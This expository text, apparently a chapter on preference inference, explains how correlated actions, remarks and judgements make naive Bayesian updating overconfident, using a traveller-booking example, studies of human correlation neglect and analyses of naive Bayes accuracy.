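### Repeated remarks

People return to the same few topics, so one remark predicts the next well even among people who share a preference. The diagram has a point for the person's habits of speech, with an arrow to every remark. If this point has no arrow to the booking, the booking remains independent of the remarks, but the remarks depend on each other.

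In the traveller example, the 60% likelihood could mean that each price-minded traveller says "the cheapest one" on 60% of trips, deciding afresh every time. It could also mean that 60% of them always say it and 40% never do. We can't tell which is true from data with only one remark per traveller.

| Remarks on three trips | Each traveller decides afresh | Each traveller has a fixed habit |
|---|---|---|
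| "The cheapest one" every time | 64:1 for price | 4:1 for price |
| Never "the cheapest one" | 9.6:1 for comfort | 2.1:1 for comfort |

An observer who counts each repetition of a habitual phrase as new evidence will exaggerate what the first one suggested. Real travellers' remarks are probably neither purely habitual nor fully independent. Lin and colleagues found that players' remarks overlapped across rounds, partly because players tended to mention the features they felt most strongly about. A traveller who mentions JetBlue on every trip may also dislike stopovers, but the observer won't learn this from a fifth mention of JetBlue.

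### Saying what is not yet obvious

People also choose their words to add what their actions haven't already shown. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' household problems, a person puts three plates on the table and then asks "Could you get the forks and knives?" The plates already show how many are needed, so the person doesn't need to give a number. An observer who heard only the request might wrongly conclude that the number didn't matter.

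In the diagram, one arrow runs from the action to the choice of topic, and another from the choice of topic to the words. In Sumers and colleagues' shape-collecting game, teachers began by describing which shapes were good, then switched to praise and criticism as the learners improved. The trend reversed at the sixth level, where learners scored poorly. The teachers' choice of topic therefore depended on what the learner had just done as well as on the value of the shapes.

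Selection can make a remark much stronger evidence than its average likelihood suggests. Suppose price-minded travellers say "more legroom next time" 10% of the time, whatever they booked. Comfort-minded travellers say it 60% of the time after booking the cheapest, cramped flight, but only 10% of the time after booking a roomier one, because they already have the legroom. Since 20% of them book the cheapest flight, they say it with an average probability of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. Now suppose a traveller books the cheapest flight, which puts the odds at 4:1 for price, and then makes the remark. A naive observer uses the average, divides the odds by 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, and still favours price by 2:1. An observer who uses the 60% rate for the cheapest flight correctly divides by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, which gives 1.5:1 for comfort.

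### Choosing how to give feedback

A person who can give several kinds of feedback also reveals something by choosing between them. Someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it. Jeon and colleagues call this decision a meta-choice, and model it with another Boltzmann formula. If V_i is the average reward of the robot behaviour that would result from using feedback type i, then

P(type i | r) = exp(β₀ × V_i) / Σ exp(β₀ × V_j),

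where the sum runs over every type j available. The average V_i allows for the person's mistakes in using that type, and β₀ measures how reliably they pick the better type. The likelihood of a particular piece of feedback, c, of type i is then

P(c | r) = P(type i | r) × P(c | r, type i).

The plain product of likelihoods contains only the last factor, as if someone had handed the person an off switch and asked them to choose whether to press it.

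Suppose a booking program is about to buy a flight with a reward of −2 for either sort of traveller. The traveller can cancel, which has a reward of 1, or use the "change flight" button, which offers one roomy flight. That flight has a reward of 2 for a comfort-minded traveller and 0 for a price-minded one. We set every β to 1.

| | Cares most about price | Cares most about comfort |
|---|---|---|
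| Cancels, given only a cancel button | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average reward from using the cancel button | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Average reward from using "change flight" | 0 | 2 |
| Uses the cancel button, given both | 0.70 | 0.24 |

In the plain product, the cancellation counts as no evidence, because both sorts of traveller would prefer no flight to this one. Including the meta-choice gives a likelihood ratio of 2.9 in favour of price, because a comfort-minded traveller would probably have changed to the roomy flight instead of cancelling.

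Jeon and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where a robot had to reach a goal and might cross lava. A simulated person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. Switching it off was best in one layout, where every available correction led through lava, and correcting the path was best in the other. A robot that considered which type of feedback the person chose (the meta-choice) could rule out more reward functions than one that used only the feedback itself. When the person switched it off in the first layout, it could be more confident that lava was bad. When the person corrected its path in the second, it learned how important the goal was, because the person could have switched it off.

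With β₀ = 0, the simulated person chose the type of feedback at random, and the two robots did equally well in new environments. The advantage of considering the meta-choice grew as β₀ increased. This is to be expected, because the simulated person followed the formula that the robot assumed.

Jeon and colleagues also tested giving the robot the wrong value of β₀. When the person's choice between types was uninformative but the robot treated it as informative, the robot's beliefs became badly wrong and it made worse choices. When the true value was 2.5 or more, mistakes about it had little effect on the robot's beliefs. They advise dropping the assumption that the choice is informative for people who seem poor at choosing between types.

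Convenience may be a bigger problem than randomness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which people usually preferred to re-rank a robot's suggestions when there were many possible actions, and to make small improvements when the task was complex. Similarly, a traveller may cancel because the cancel button is large and the other option is hidden in a menu. Jeon and colleagues suggest including the person's effort in the reward, but the observer would then have to estimate how much effort each type of feedback takes.

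If the observer decides which kind of feedback to request, the person does not make the meta-choice. Jeon and colleagues consider conditional independence natural in that case, because the person considers only one type at a time. However, a tight budget could still influence every answer.

### Hypotheses that are too coarse

Sometimes the shared cause is a part of the preference that the observer's hypotheses leave out. The diagram then has an arrow from the label "cares most about price" to a more specific trait, and arrows from that trait to the action and the words. Knowing the label doesn't block the path through the trait, so the action and the words can still be correlated, as they were in the earlier example of the mixed group of travellers labelled "not price".

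Claveau and Grenier use the same diagram for scientific evidence. In their example, the hypothesis that climate change is proceeding faster than expected makes various regional effects more likely without guaranteeing any of them. Two teams that report on one region may both be right about it, but they are reporting the same effect.

Suppose 80% of price-minded travellers and 20% of comfort-minded ones refuse to pay more than $200 for a flight. The observer sees the traveller turn down a $210 flight and later hears "I never go over 200". If both reveal the limit without error, each has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own. Their combined likelihood ratio is still only 4, because both establish the same fact. If they had revealed two unrelated traits, each four times as common among the price-minded, the combined ratio would be 16.

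A limit of this kind has the same effect on the odds as a tight budget. But the $200 limit is part of what the traveller wants, so the observer should add it to the hypotheses and use it on later trips. A tight budget this month is a circumstance, and an observer who mistakes it for a preference will keep booking cramped flights after the traveller's finances recover.

Hypotheses that were too coarse could not cause this problem in Lin and colleagues' flight game. Each player received a secret preference made up of eight numbers, each with one of five values, so there were 390,625 possible preferences. The program described preferences using the same eight features as the game. Real travellers have reasons that no such list contains, like having a sister who lives near one of the airports.

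### The observer's own errors

A person's actions and words may be conditionally independent while the observer's mistakes about them are not. In the diagram for this case, an arrow runs from the observer's model to each observation's estimated likelihood, so a single fault in the model can distort all the estimates.

Suppose a language model overstates the likelihood ratio for price by a factor of 1.5 every time it scores an observation. After ten observations, the odds are too high by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If each error were equally likely to go in either direction, independently of the others, most of them would cancel, and the odds would typically be off by a factor of about 3.6.

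The models of instructions and moves from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and from Ying and colleagues could have this problem, because the likelihoods of words and moves both depend on the same planning program. If the planner failed to find a short route to the red gem, a person's words about that route and their moves along it would both make them seem unlikely to want the gem. Larian and colleagues run a similar risk because they begin with one Boltzmann formula and one β for every kind of feedback, so a mistake in β would affect every kind.

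Lin and colleagues measured how much damage a model's misreadings can do. Their program for identifying the flight that a remark referred to was right 74% of the time. They tried skipping the update whenever it was wrong. After six remarks, the full model then led the version that read words only as descriptions by 6 percentage points, about 4 more than without the skipping. An observer couldn't skip these updates in practice, because that requires already knowing the right flight. But they suggest that a booking website could let people click on the flight they want as well as describe it. The click would replace the program's guess, so a misreading of the words could no longer corrupt the evidence from the action.

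Using a separate model for each channel should also help, provided the models don't make the same mistakes. Lin and colleagues trained separate models to link words to flights and words to preferences, but both learned from the same players' remarks, so an odd phrase in the data could have misled both.

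## How large the error is and which way it points

A remark that only names the flight already booked repeats the evidence of the booking. An observer who counts one observation k times multiplies the odds by L^k instead of L, where L is the observation's likelihood ratio. For the traveller, L is 4 and k is 2, which gives 16:1 instead of 4:1. Each further remark about the same booking, if counted as new evidence, multiplies the error by another 4.

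| Times the observer counts the booking | Odds for price | Probability of price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 4:1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16:1 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 64:1 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 1,024:1 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 1,048,576:1 | 0.999999 |

By the last row, the observer thinks there is about a one in a million chance that the traveller cares most about comfort, although the true figure is still one in five.

When all the evidence is one repeated observation, the observer favours the right hypothesis too strongly. When there is also other evidence, repetition can make the observer favour the wrong one. Suppose the traveller books the cheapest flight, mentions it three times, and pays for a much better seat on a separate trip. The booking has a ratio of 4 in favour of price, and the better seat has a ratio of 10 in favour of comfort. Counting the booking once gives the correct odds of 10 / 4, or 2.5:1 for comfort.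 Naive updating counts it four times, which gives 4⁴ / 10, or about 26:1 for price.

### The effective number of observations

Most evidence overlaps only partly. Suppose the observer wants to know the most a traveller would pay for extra legroom, and gets n answers on different occasions. Each answer is the true limit plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two answers have a correlation of c. The variance of the average answer is then

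σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × c] / n.

This is because the sum of the errors contains n variances of σ² and n × (n − 1) covariances of c × σ², and taking the average divides the total by n². The average of m independent answers would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / [1 + (n − 1) × c],

which is the effective number of observations. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the average contains everything the answers reveal about the limit, so n correlated answers justify exactly the same beliefs as m independent ones with the same average.

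| Answers | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 5 | 2 |

Any number of answers is worth at most 1/c independent ones. If each answer is typically $10 off and c is 0.2, the average of ten is about $5.30 off, and the average of a million is still about $4.50 off. Part of the error is shared by all the answers, perhaps because the traveller misunderstands what extra legroom is, and averaging can't remove it.

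The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which remarks that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". It also shows that if an observer starts with even odds between two possible limits and treats the n answers as independent, the resulting log-odds are too large by a factor of n / m, or 1 + (n − 1) × c. For ten answers at c = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so naive odds of 1,000:1 should be about 12:1. Even a tiny correlation matters in a long record. With 100 answers and c = 0.01, the factor is about 2, and the same naive odds should be about 32:1.

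Correlations between human experts are often substantial. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, for which the formula gives 1.6 effective forecasters. That is probably too low, because the c in the formula is the correlation between errors. Forecasts are also correlated because they all follow the truth, and that part shouldn't count against them. In other fields, Broomell and Budescu report correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 between experts. They think the main reason is that experts rely on the same few facts, or on facts that are themselves correlated.

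Researchers can measure the correlation between errors directly when the right answers are known. Two studies have done this for panels of language models that judge texts, which is relevant to an observer who asks several models to score the same remark. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that figure above 2.6. Differences in question difficulty accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall relative to independent voting.

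All nine models agreed on 319 of the questions, and they were right on 290 (90.9%). If they had voted independently, a unanimous verdict would have been right 99.99% of the time. The odds of being right were therefore about 10:1 instead of 10,000:1. Dividing the logarithm of 10,000 by 9 / 2.18 gives odds of about 9:1, very close to the 10:1 Kohli observed. The match may be partly luck, since the derivation above was for numerical answers, not votes.

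Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that the effective number does not predict how often a majority will be right. They tested ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which gives an effective number of 3.5. Three much stronger models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.56, which gives an effective number of 1.4, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. But on the 400 pairs that both panels judged, the majority of the three was right 93% of the time, against 60% for the ten. An observer would do better to trust the three, without counting their agreement as three separate confirmations.

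To see how often the naive calculation would change a conclusion, they repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one part of the data and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one set of responses. In 28% of these draws, the preference was significant when every vote counted as a separate observation but not when each pair counted once. On mathematics questions, this happened at most 2% of the time.

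### When the naive rule learns too little

If two answers have errors with a correlation of −0.5, the formula gives 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4, so they are worth four independent answers. Suppose a traveller tends to overspend on impulse when booking and then, out of embarrassment, understates their limit when asked. The booking usually suggests too high a limit when the stated figure is too low, so the errors partly cancel in the average. An observer who assumes independence will therefore be underconfident. In a long record, the errors can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. With ten answers, a common correlation below −1/9 is impossible, because it would make the variance of their average negative.

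Positive correlation can also add information if one source is much noisier than the other. Suppose the traveller's stated limit is typically $10 off, an estimate from past bookings is typically $30 off, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9 because optimism about money inflates both. An observer who knows these figures can work out most of the shared error from the difference between the two estimates and subtract it. The best combination is typically only $6 off.

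A naive observer, in contrast, gives the stated limit 90% of the weight and the bookings 10%, and expects to be about $9.50 off. This is overconfident, because the weighted average is actually about $11.80 off. That is worse than using the stated limit alone, and a much better estimate was available.

Naive Bayes fails most severely when two observations are informative only in combination. Suppose a traveller describes a cheap, cramped flight as "lovely" or "dreadful", in an earnest or a joking tone. Price-minded travellers liked the flight and comfort-minded ones hated it. Both groups joke half the time, and when joking they say the opposite of what they mean.

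| | "Lovely", earnest | "Lovely", joking | "Dreadful", earnest | "Dreadful", joking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares most about price | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cares most about comfort | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Naive product for either | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both kinds of traveller say "lovely" half the time and joke half the time, so words and tone each have a likelihood ratio of 1. The naive observer stays at even odds, even after a hundred remarks. An observer who considers words and tone together can tell which kind of traveller is speaking after a single remark.

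Few people joke half the time, so suppose both sorts of traveller joke a fifth of the time. Then "lovely" alone has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 in favour of price, and the tone alone still has a ratio of 1. A traveller who says "lovely" as a joke must be comfort-minded, but the naive odds are 4:1 for price. As jokes become rarer, the naive rule is right more often, but it is also more confident when it is wrong.

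### Long documents

In practice, overconfidence is the more familiar problem, especially with text. Bennett (2000), in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes’ Posterior Estimates*, argued that the naive posterior approaches 0 or 1 exponentially as a document gets longer. Suppose each word shifts the natural log-odds towards one of two classes by d on average. After n words, the log-odds have moved by about n × d, and the probability of the other class is roughly proportional to exp(−n × d). If d is 0.1, each word multiplies the odds by only about 1.1 on average. Starting from even odds, 100 words give about 22,000:1, and doubling the length to 200 words squares the odds to nearly 500 million to one.

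A naive classifier treats each word as fresh evidence, but as Bennett put it, "adding new words does not always correspond to new information". A flight review that mentions "cramped" and "legroom" is likely to mention "knees" too, whatever else the reviewer thinks about flying, and the classifier counts all three words in full.

If each word adds 0.1 to the log-odds, a 1,000-word document gives log-odds of 100, or odds of about 10⁴³ to 1. If those odds were accurate, the classifier would make about one mistake in 10⁴³ such documents, but real classifiers make mistakes often.

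Bennett also tried a correction that slows this growth, and chose its parameters by maximum likelihood, meaning the values under which the correct labels were most probable. A common correction of this kind rescales the naive log-odds, s, before the usual S-shaped curve turns them into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))),

where a sets the steepness of the curve and b its position. With a = 1 and b = 0, this returns the naive probability. With a = 0.05 and b = 0, log-odds of 100 become 5, or about 150:1.

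A curve that always rises can't change which of two documents looks more likely to belong to a class, but it can move the point where the probability crosses one half, and many documents may then be misclassified.

The curve can also fit badly. According to Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, this kind of correction suits scores that are normally distributed within each class. Naive Bayes scores are often heavily skewed, and the correction can then easily make the probabilities worse. The overconfidence itself is well established. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, which compared several learning methods, also found that naive Bayes pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. Boosted decision trees, which combine many simple rules, pushed them away from 0 and 1.

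### The cost of not asking

The difference between 0.80 and 0.94 matters when the observer has to decide whether to act or find out more. Suppose an assistant is about to book the traveller's next flight. Booking the wrong kind carries a loss of 10, and asking the traveller first carries a loss of 1 and always gets the right answer.

| Probability of price | Expected cost of booking without asking | Cost of asking | Better choice |
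|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (correct) | 0.20 × 10 = 2.0 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.94 (naive) | 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 | 1 | Book |

The assistant should ask unless the probability is above 0.90. If the remark only named the flight, 375 out of 1,000 travellers book the cheapest flight and say "the cheapest one". Of these, 300 care most about price and 75 about comfort. A naive assistant books a cheap flight for all 375 and predicts about 22 complaints, but it gets 75. The total loss is 750, compared with 375 if it had asked all 375 travellers.

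In this example, the error changes the decision whenever the penalty for asking a question is between 0.6 and 2. A more cautious threshold helps only until more correlated evidence accumulates. If the penalty for a wrong booking were 100, the assistant should ask unless the probability was above 0.99. But a traveller who books the cheapest flight and mentions it three times brings the naive odds to 256:1, a probability of 0.996, and the assistant again doesn't ask. The mistake is also hard to detect, because the assistant skips the question that would have produced the evidence to correct it.

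Underconfidence does less harm here. A naive assistant that hears "lovely" in an earnest tone, from a traveller who jokes half the time, stays at even odds and asks an unnecessary question, for a loss of 1. An assistant that wrongly stays silent risks a loss of 10. The balance would change if asking carried a large loss or the traveller couldn't be reached.

Mistakes often differ in severity outside travel too. *Improved Naive Bayes for Extremely Skewed Misclassification Costs* notes that naive Bayes often classifies with surprising accuracy but gives poor estimates of confidence. When one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, the right decision depends on small differences between high probabilities, and naive Bayes distorts these differences most.

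### People make the same mistake

Experiments suggest that people often miss repetition in evidence, even when it is much clearer than it would be to a human travel agent hearing a remark that only repeats a booking. Economists call this correlation neglect, and the best-known evidence is in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019).

Participants had to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container, and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but noisy estimate. In the control group, participants saw all four estimates. In the other group, they saw computer A's estimate and the reports of three intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer. The instructions explained this with a diagram, and participants had to calculate some of the intermediaries' reports before they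 could start.

In one task, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75. Participants in the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the original estimates by doubling each report and subtracting 12. Someone who averaged the four reports instead would answer 9.88, giving computer A's estimate of 12 a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4. The median answer in this group was 9.2.

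Enke and Zimmermann scored answers on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the answer a person would give if they ignored the overlap completely. They took each participant's median score over ten tasks, then the median of those scores in each group.

| Version of the task | Participants | Median neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent estimates (control) | 47 | 0.05 |
| Overlapping reports | 47 | 0.68 |
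| Overlapping reports, triple stakes | 47 | 0.65 |
| Overlapping reports, simpler task | 47 | 0.00 |
| Overlapping reports, hint to think about what the intermediaries do | 46 | 0.09 |
| Overlapping reports, advice to work out the computers' estimates | 47 | 0.00 |
| Independent estimates, some multiplied by 1.5 | 46 | 0.00 |

More money made almost no difference. Participants did not improve over the ten tasks, but they received no feedback. The hint worked even though it contained no new information, so most participants could do the arithmetic but didn't see that they needed to. They had no trouble undoing a multiplication in the last version, so they weren't taking every number at face value. Repetition seems to be harder to notice than other distortions.

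People also differed widely around the median. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a model with three types of participant, in which about 14% were close to correct, 69% were at 0.83 on the scale, and the remaining 17% were in between and very inconsistent.

Trading didn't remove the error. In another experiment, 288 participants bought and sold assets whose value they had to estimate from the same kinds of information. Median neglect was 0.69 with overlapping reports and 0.04 without, and market prices were wrong in the direction that double counting predicts. In a more natural task, included in an earlier version of the study from 2013, Enke and Zimmermann asked participants to estimate German economic growth from two newspaper articles that reported overlapping forecasts, and again found significant neglect.

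Later experiments found that people also misjudge how noisy a source is. *Belief formation under signal correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2024) found that people give too much weight to strongly correlated signals and too little to weakly correlated ones. Hossain and Okui's 2019 working paper gives the full design. Participants saw ten forecasts of a company's earnings in each of 50 rounds, drawn from two groups. In one group, the errors were independent, with a variance of 500. In the other, the error variance was 265, of which 250 was common to the whole group in the "strong" version and 15 in the "weak" version.

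Suppose five forecasts come from each group. The average of the independent group has a variance of 500 / 5 = 100. The average of the correlated group has a variance of 250 + 15 / 5 = 253 in the strong version and 15 + 250 / 5 = 65 in the weak version. Someone who ignores the correlation will use 265 / 5 = 53 in both versions. The best weight for each group's average is proportional to one divided by the variance of that average.

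| Weight on the correlated group | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Ignores the correlation | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Also uses standard deviations in place of variances | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Ignoring the correlation can only make the weight too high. The last row adds a second mistake, which makes people less sensitive to differences in noise. With both mistakes, the weight is far too high in the strong version and slightly too low in the weak one. Hossain and Okui found this pattern. They estimated that their participants neglected correlation almost completely and treated the standard deviation roughly as if it were the variance.

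Their participants also gave too little weight to evidence that was new. After each prediction, they saw the average prediction of everyone in the session. Other people had received different forecasts, so the best response was normally to adopt this average. Participants still gave their own first prediction 19% to 26% of the weight.

Correlation neglect also affects people's plans. *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching* (Rees-Jones, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants chose which schools to apply to. They tended to choose well when each school decided independently. When the schools all used the same ranking of applicants, so that rejection by one made rejection by the next more likely, participants applied too ambitiously and left out attractive safe options.

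Motives may also affect the error. Bolte and Fan found signs that people overlook the correlation between signals when the signals are flattering, such as good news about their own IQ test. The effect disappeared when the question was not about them, and it was too small to make their final beliefs significantly lopsided. A travel agent who earns a commission on expensive seats might likewise be slower to notice that two hints that a customer likes comfort are really the same evidence, though no one in these experiments was judging another person's preferences.

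## When the false assumption does no harm

Counting the same evidence twice often makes no difference to what the observer does. If the traveller only names the flight, an observer who correctly stops at odds of 4:1 and one who reaches 16:1 both conclude that the traveller cares most about price. Both are right for 80% of such travellers, and they differ only in how often they expect to be wrong.

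An observer who needs only the most probable preference can judge the rule by zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, regardless of confidence, so 0.94 is as good as 0.80. If the observer needs the probability itself, they have to use a measure based on squared error, such as the Brier score, on which 0.80 does better.

### A duplicated observation

Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, worked out when a naive observer still makes the best choice. They begin with three observations, A, B and C, and two equally probable classes, which here can be price and comfort. B is an exact copy of A, and C is independent of A. Let p be the probability of price given A alone, and q the probability of price given C alone. The correct rule ignores B and picks price when p × q is greater than (1 − p) × (1 − q),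 which simplifies to

q > 1 − p.

The naive rule counts A twice, so it picks price when p² × q is greater than (1 − p)² × (1 − q), or

q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.35. The two rules disagree because q falls between the naive boundary at 0.31 and the correct one at 0.40. In odds, A favours price by 1.5:1 and C favours comfort by about 1.9:1. The correct total is 1.2:1 for comfort, but the naive total is 1.2:1 for price. Choosing price, as the naive rule does, is right 45% of the time, compared with 55% for choosing comfort.

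On a square with p along one side and q along the other, the two rules disagree over only about 10% of the area. They disagree where A and C point in opposite directions and A, the duplicated observation, is weaker. Counting A four times raises the share to 17%, and adding more copies moves it toward 25%, because C then has almost no influence on the choice.

Their Theorem 1 covers any problem with two classes. Let p now be the true probability of price given everything the observer has seen, and let r and s be the naive products (prior times likelihoods) for price and comfort. The naive choice is the best possible exactly when

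p ≥ 1/2 and r ≥ s, or p ≤ 1/2 and r ≤ s.

When choosing the more probable of two hypotheses, the size of the error doesn't matter as long as the true probability and the naive estimate are on the same side of one half. In Domingos and Pazzani's example, the true probability is 0.51 and the naive estimate is 0.99, yet the choice is still optimal.

They also show that the condition holds in half the volume of all possible combinations of p, r and s, whereas the naive probabilities minimise squared error only along a line. The half is less impressive than it sounds, because it comes from letting p vary freely whatever r and s are, and any rule for choosing would then be optimal half the time. We need data to know how often the naive choice is right in practice.

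### Accuracy on real data

Domingos and Pazzani compared naive Bayes with three leading learning programs of the time on 28 standard data sets, from medical diagnoses to voting records. The three were C4.5, which builds decision trees; PEBLS, which compares each new case with stored ones; and CN2, which learns if-then rules. They trained each program on a random two thirds of the data and had it classify the rest, 20 times per data set.

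| | Average accuracy | Data sets where naive Bayes did better / worse | Significantly better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 79.1% | | |
| C4.5 | 77.2% | 19 / 9 | 12 / 8 |
| PEBLS | 77.6% | 16 / 11 | 12 / 6 |
| CN2 | 76.2% | 20 / 8 | 16 / 6 |

One possible explanation was that the attributes in these data sets were nearly independent given the class. To check, the researchers measured how strongly each pair of attributes depended on each other given the class. The average was high (0.47) for a data set on labour contracts, where naive Bayes was the most accurate program at 91.3%. It was close to zero (0.015) for one on chess endgames, where naive Bayes was the least accurate at 88.0%, compared with 99.2% for C4.5. Across the data sets, average dependence explained 4% of the variation in naive Bayes's advantage over C4.5, and less than 1% of the variation in its advantage over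 each of the other two programs. The measure covers only pairs of attributes, so it would miss a dependence that appears only among three or more.

These results compare naive Bayes with the rival methods of 1997. Domingos and Pazzani note that another researcher had already found that C4.5 tended to outperform naive Bayes on larger data sets, with thousands to tens of thousands of examples. Wikipedia's *Naive Bayes classifier* cites a 2006 comparison in which boosted trees and random forests, which both combine many decision trees, also outperformed it. Zaidi, Cerquides and colleagues (2013) cite studies from 1987 to 2001 as evidence that the accuracy of naive Bayes compares very well with that of decision trees and rule learners, especially when data is scarce, but they call its probability estimates "often suboptimal".

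### Dependences that cancel

The dependence factor described earlier explains much of this tolerance. The naive choice is wrong only if multiplying by the factor moves the odds to the other side of 1:1. The traveller's naive odds are 16:1, so the factor would have to be below 1/16 to change the choice, but it is 1/4.

As in the earlier example, a dependence that is the same in both groups cancels out. *Top 10 algorithms in data mining* (Wu et al., 2008) shows that the correct log-odds are then still a sum with one term per observation, no matter how complicated the dependence is. But these terms may differ from the naive ones, because studying each observation separately doesn't always reveal them.

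Different dependences can also offset one another. Suppose that on another trip the traveller pays for a lounge, which has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of comfort, and then mentions the lounge. If both remarks only repeat the purchases, the correct odds for price are 4 / 3, or 1.3:1, and the naive odds are 16 / 9, or 1.8:1. Any observer who starts at even odds and counts every observation twice squares the correct odds, which never moves them from one side of 1:1 to the other.

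The prior has to be even because the naive observer counts the evidence twice but the prior only once. If comfort-minded travellers were five times as common as price-minded ones, the booking alone would leave the odds at 1.25:1 for comfort, but the naive observer who also hears the remark would reach 3.2:1 for price.

Rish, Hellerstein and Thathachar (2001) proved a general version of this in *An Analysis of Data Characteristics that Affect Naive Bayes Performance*. Naive Bayes always makes the best choice if the classes are equally probable and every observation is a one-to-one function of the first, so that any one determines the rest.

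"One-to-one" is essential. Suppose every traveller mentions the time of day of the flight they booked, and the two groups book as follows:

| | Cheap, morning | Roomy, morning | Roomy, evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares most about price | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cares most about comfort | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A traveller who books the roomy morning flight is more likely to be comfort-minded than price-minded, by 1.3:1. Once we know the booking, the traveller's words "a morning flight" add no further evidence. But 90% of price-minded travellers say them and only 60% of comfort-minded ones do, because the phrase also fits the cheap flight. The naive observer therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of price-minded, and concludes that the traveller is more likely to be price-minded, by 1.1:1.

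Rish and colleagues also simulated cases between exact copying and independence. They generated 500 random problems with two classes and two observations, each with ten possible values, and gradually added noise to the link between the observations. Naive Bayes matched the best possible rule at both extremes and did worst in between. Even there, its average error rate was only about one percentage point above the best rule's, which was about a third. So a remark that partly overlaps with the booking can be more likely to lead to the wrong choice of preference than one that repeats it exactly, although exact repetition distorts the odds more.

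The strength of the dependence fell steadily as the noise increased, so it could not predict where the errors would peak. In *An empirical study of the naive Bayes classifier*, Rish proposed another measure, the information the observations actually contain about the class minus the information they contain according to the naive model. In problems where the observations always determined the class, this difference tracked the average error closely. In noisier problems it was sometimes negative because the naive model overestimated the information, possibly through double counting. Since people's behaviour is noisy, the measure is unlikely to warn an observer of travellers reliably.

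Very predictable behaviour also limits the error. If each of n observations has one value that occurs with probability at least 1 − δ, Rish and colleagues show that the naive product is within n × δ of the true joint probability. For a group that books the cheapest flight 99% of the time and says "the cheapest one" 99% of the time, the naive probability of both is 0.98, and the true one can't be above 0.99. But this only limits the difference between the two probabilities, and Bayes' theorem uses ratios, which can still be far off. If 1% of another group book the cheapest flight and the same 1% say "the cheapest one", the naive probability of both is 0.0001 and the true one is 0.01, a hundred times higher.

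### Small samples and shared moods

Hand and Yu (2001), in *Idiot's Bayes*, reviewed the evidence that naive Bayes is "often more effective than sophisticated rules" and possible explanations for this. One explanation is that naive Bayes has low variance. A learner that estimates many numbers from little data gets many of them badly wrong, and these errors can do more harm than a false assumption of independence.

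Domingos and Pazzani tested this with artificial problems in which a set of if-then rules determined the class. With unlimited data, C4.5 would make no mistakes on these problems, while naive Bayes would still be wrong 30% to 35% of the time. Yet naive Bayes was more accurate with up to about 1,000 examples. Its advantage lasted longer when there were more attributes.

This argument is weak when there are only two channels. Suppose a travel agency knows the preferences of 50 past customers, 25 price-minded and 25 comfort-minded. About 20 of the price-minded and 5 of the comfort-minded will have booked the cheapest flight. If the remark only names the flight, an estimate of its likelihood ratio from those 25 bookers will typically be off by about 30%, while the naive ratio is too high by a factor of 4. The agency should use the estimate, even though the sample is small. With 20 observations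 per customer, the agency could learn almost nothing from 50 customers about how all the observations depend on one another, and it would be hard to improve on the naive rule.

In *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, Bickel and Levina (2004) analysed the extreme case where the number of variables grows much faster than the number of training examples. They assumed that observations in both classes follow bell-shaped distributions with the same correlations. In the worst case, a rule that estimates every correlation ends up no better than guessing, but a rule that sets them all to zero can still do well if the true correlations are not too strong.

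"Too strong" has an exact meaning here. Rescale every observation to a variance of 1, and let K be the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the smallest. K is 1 if nothing is correlated. If the best possible rule has an error rate of e, the error rate of the naive rule, even when it has perfect estimates of everything else, can be as high as

Φ(2√K / (1 + K) × Φ⁻¹(e)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

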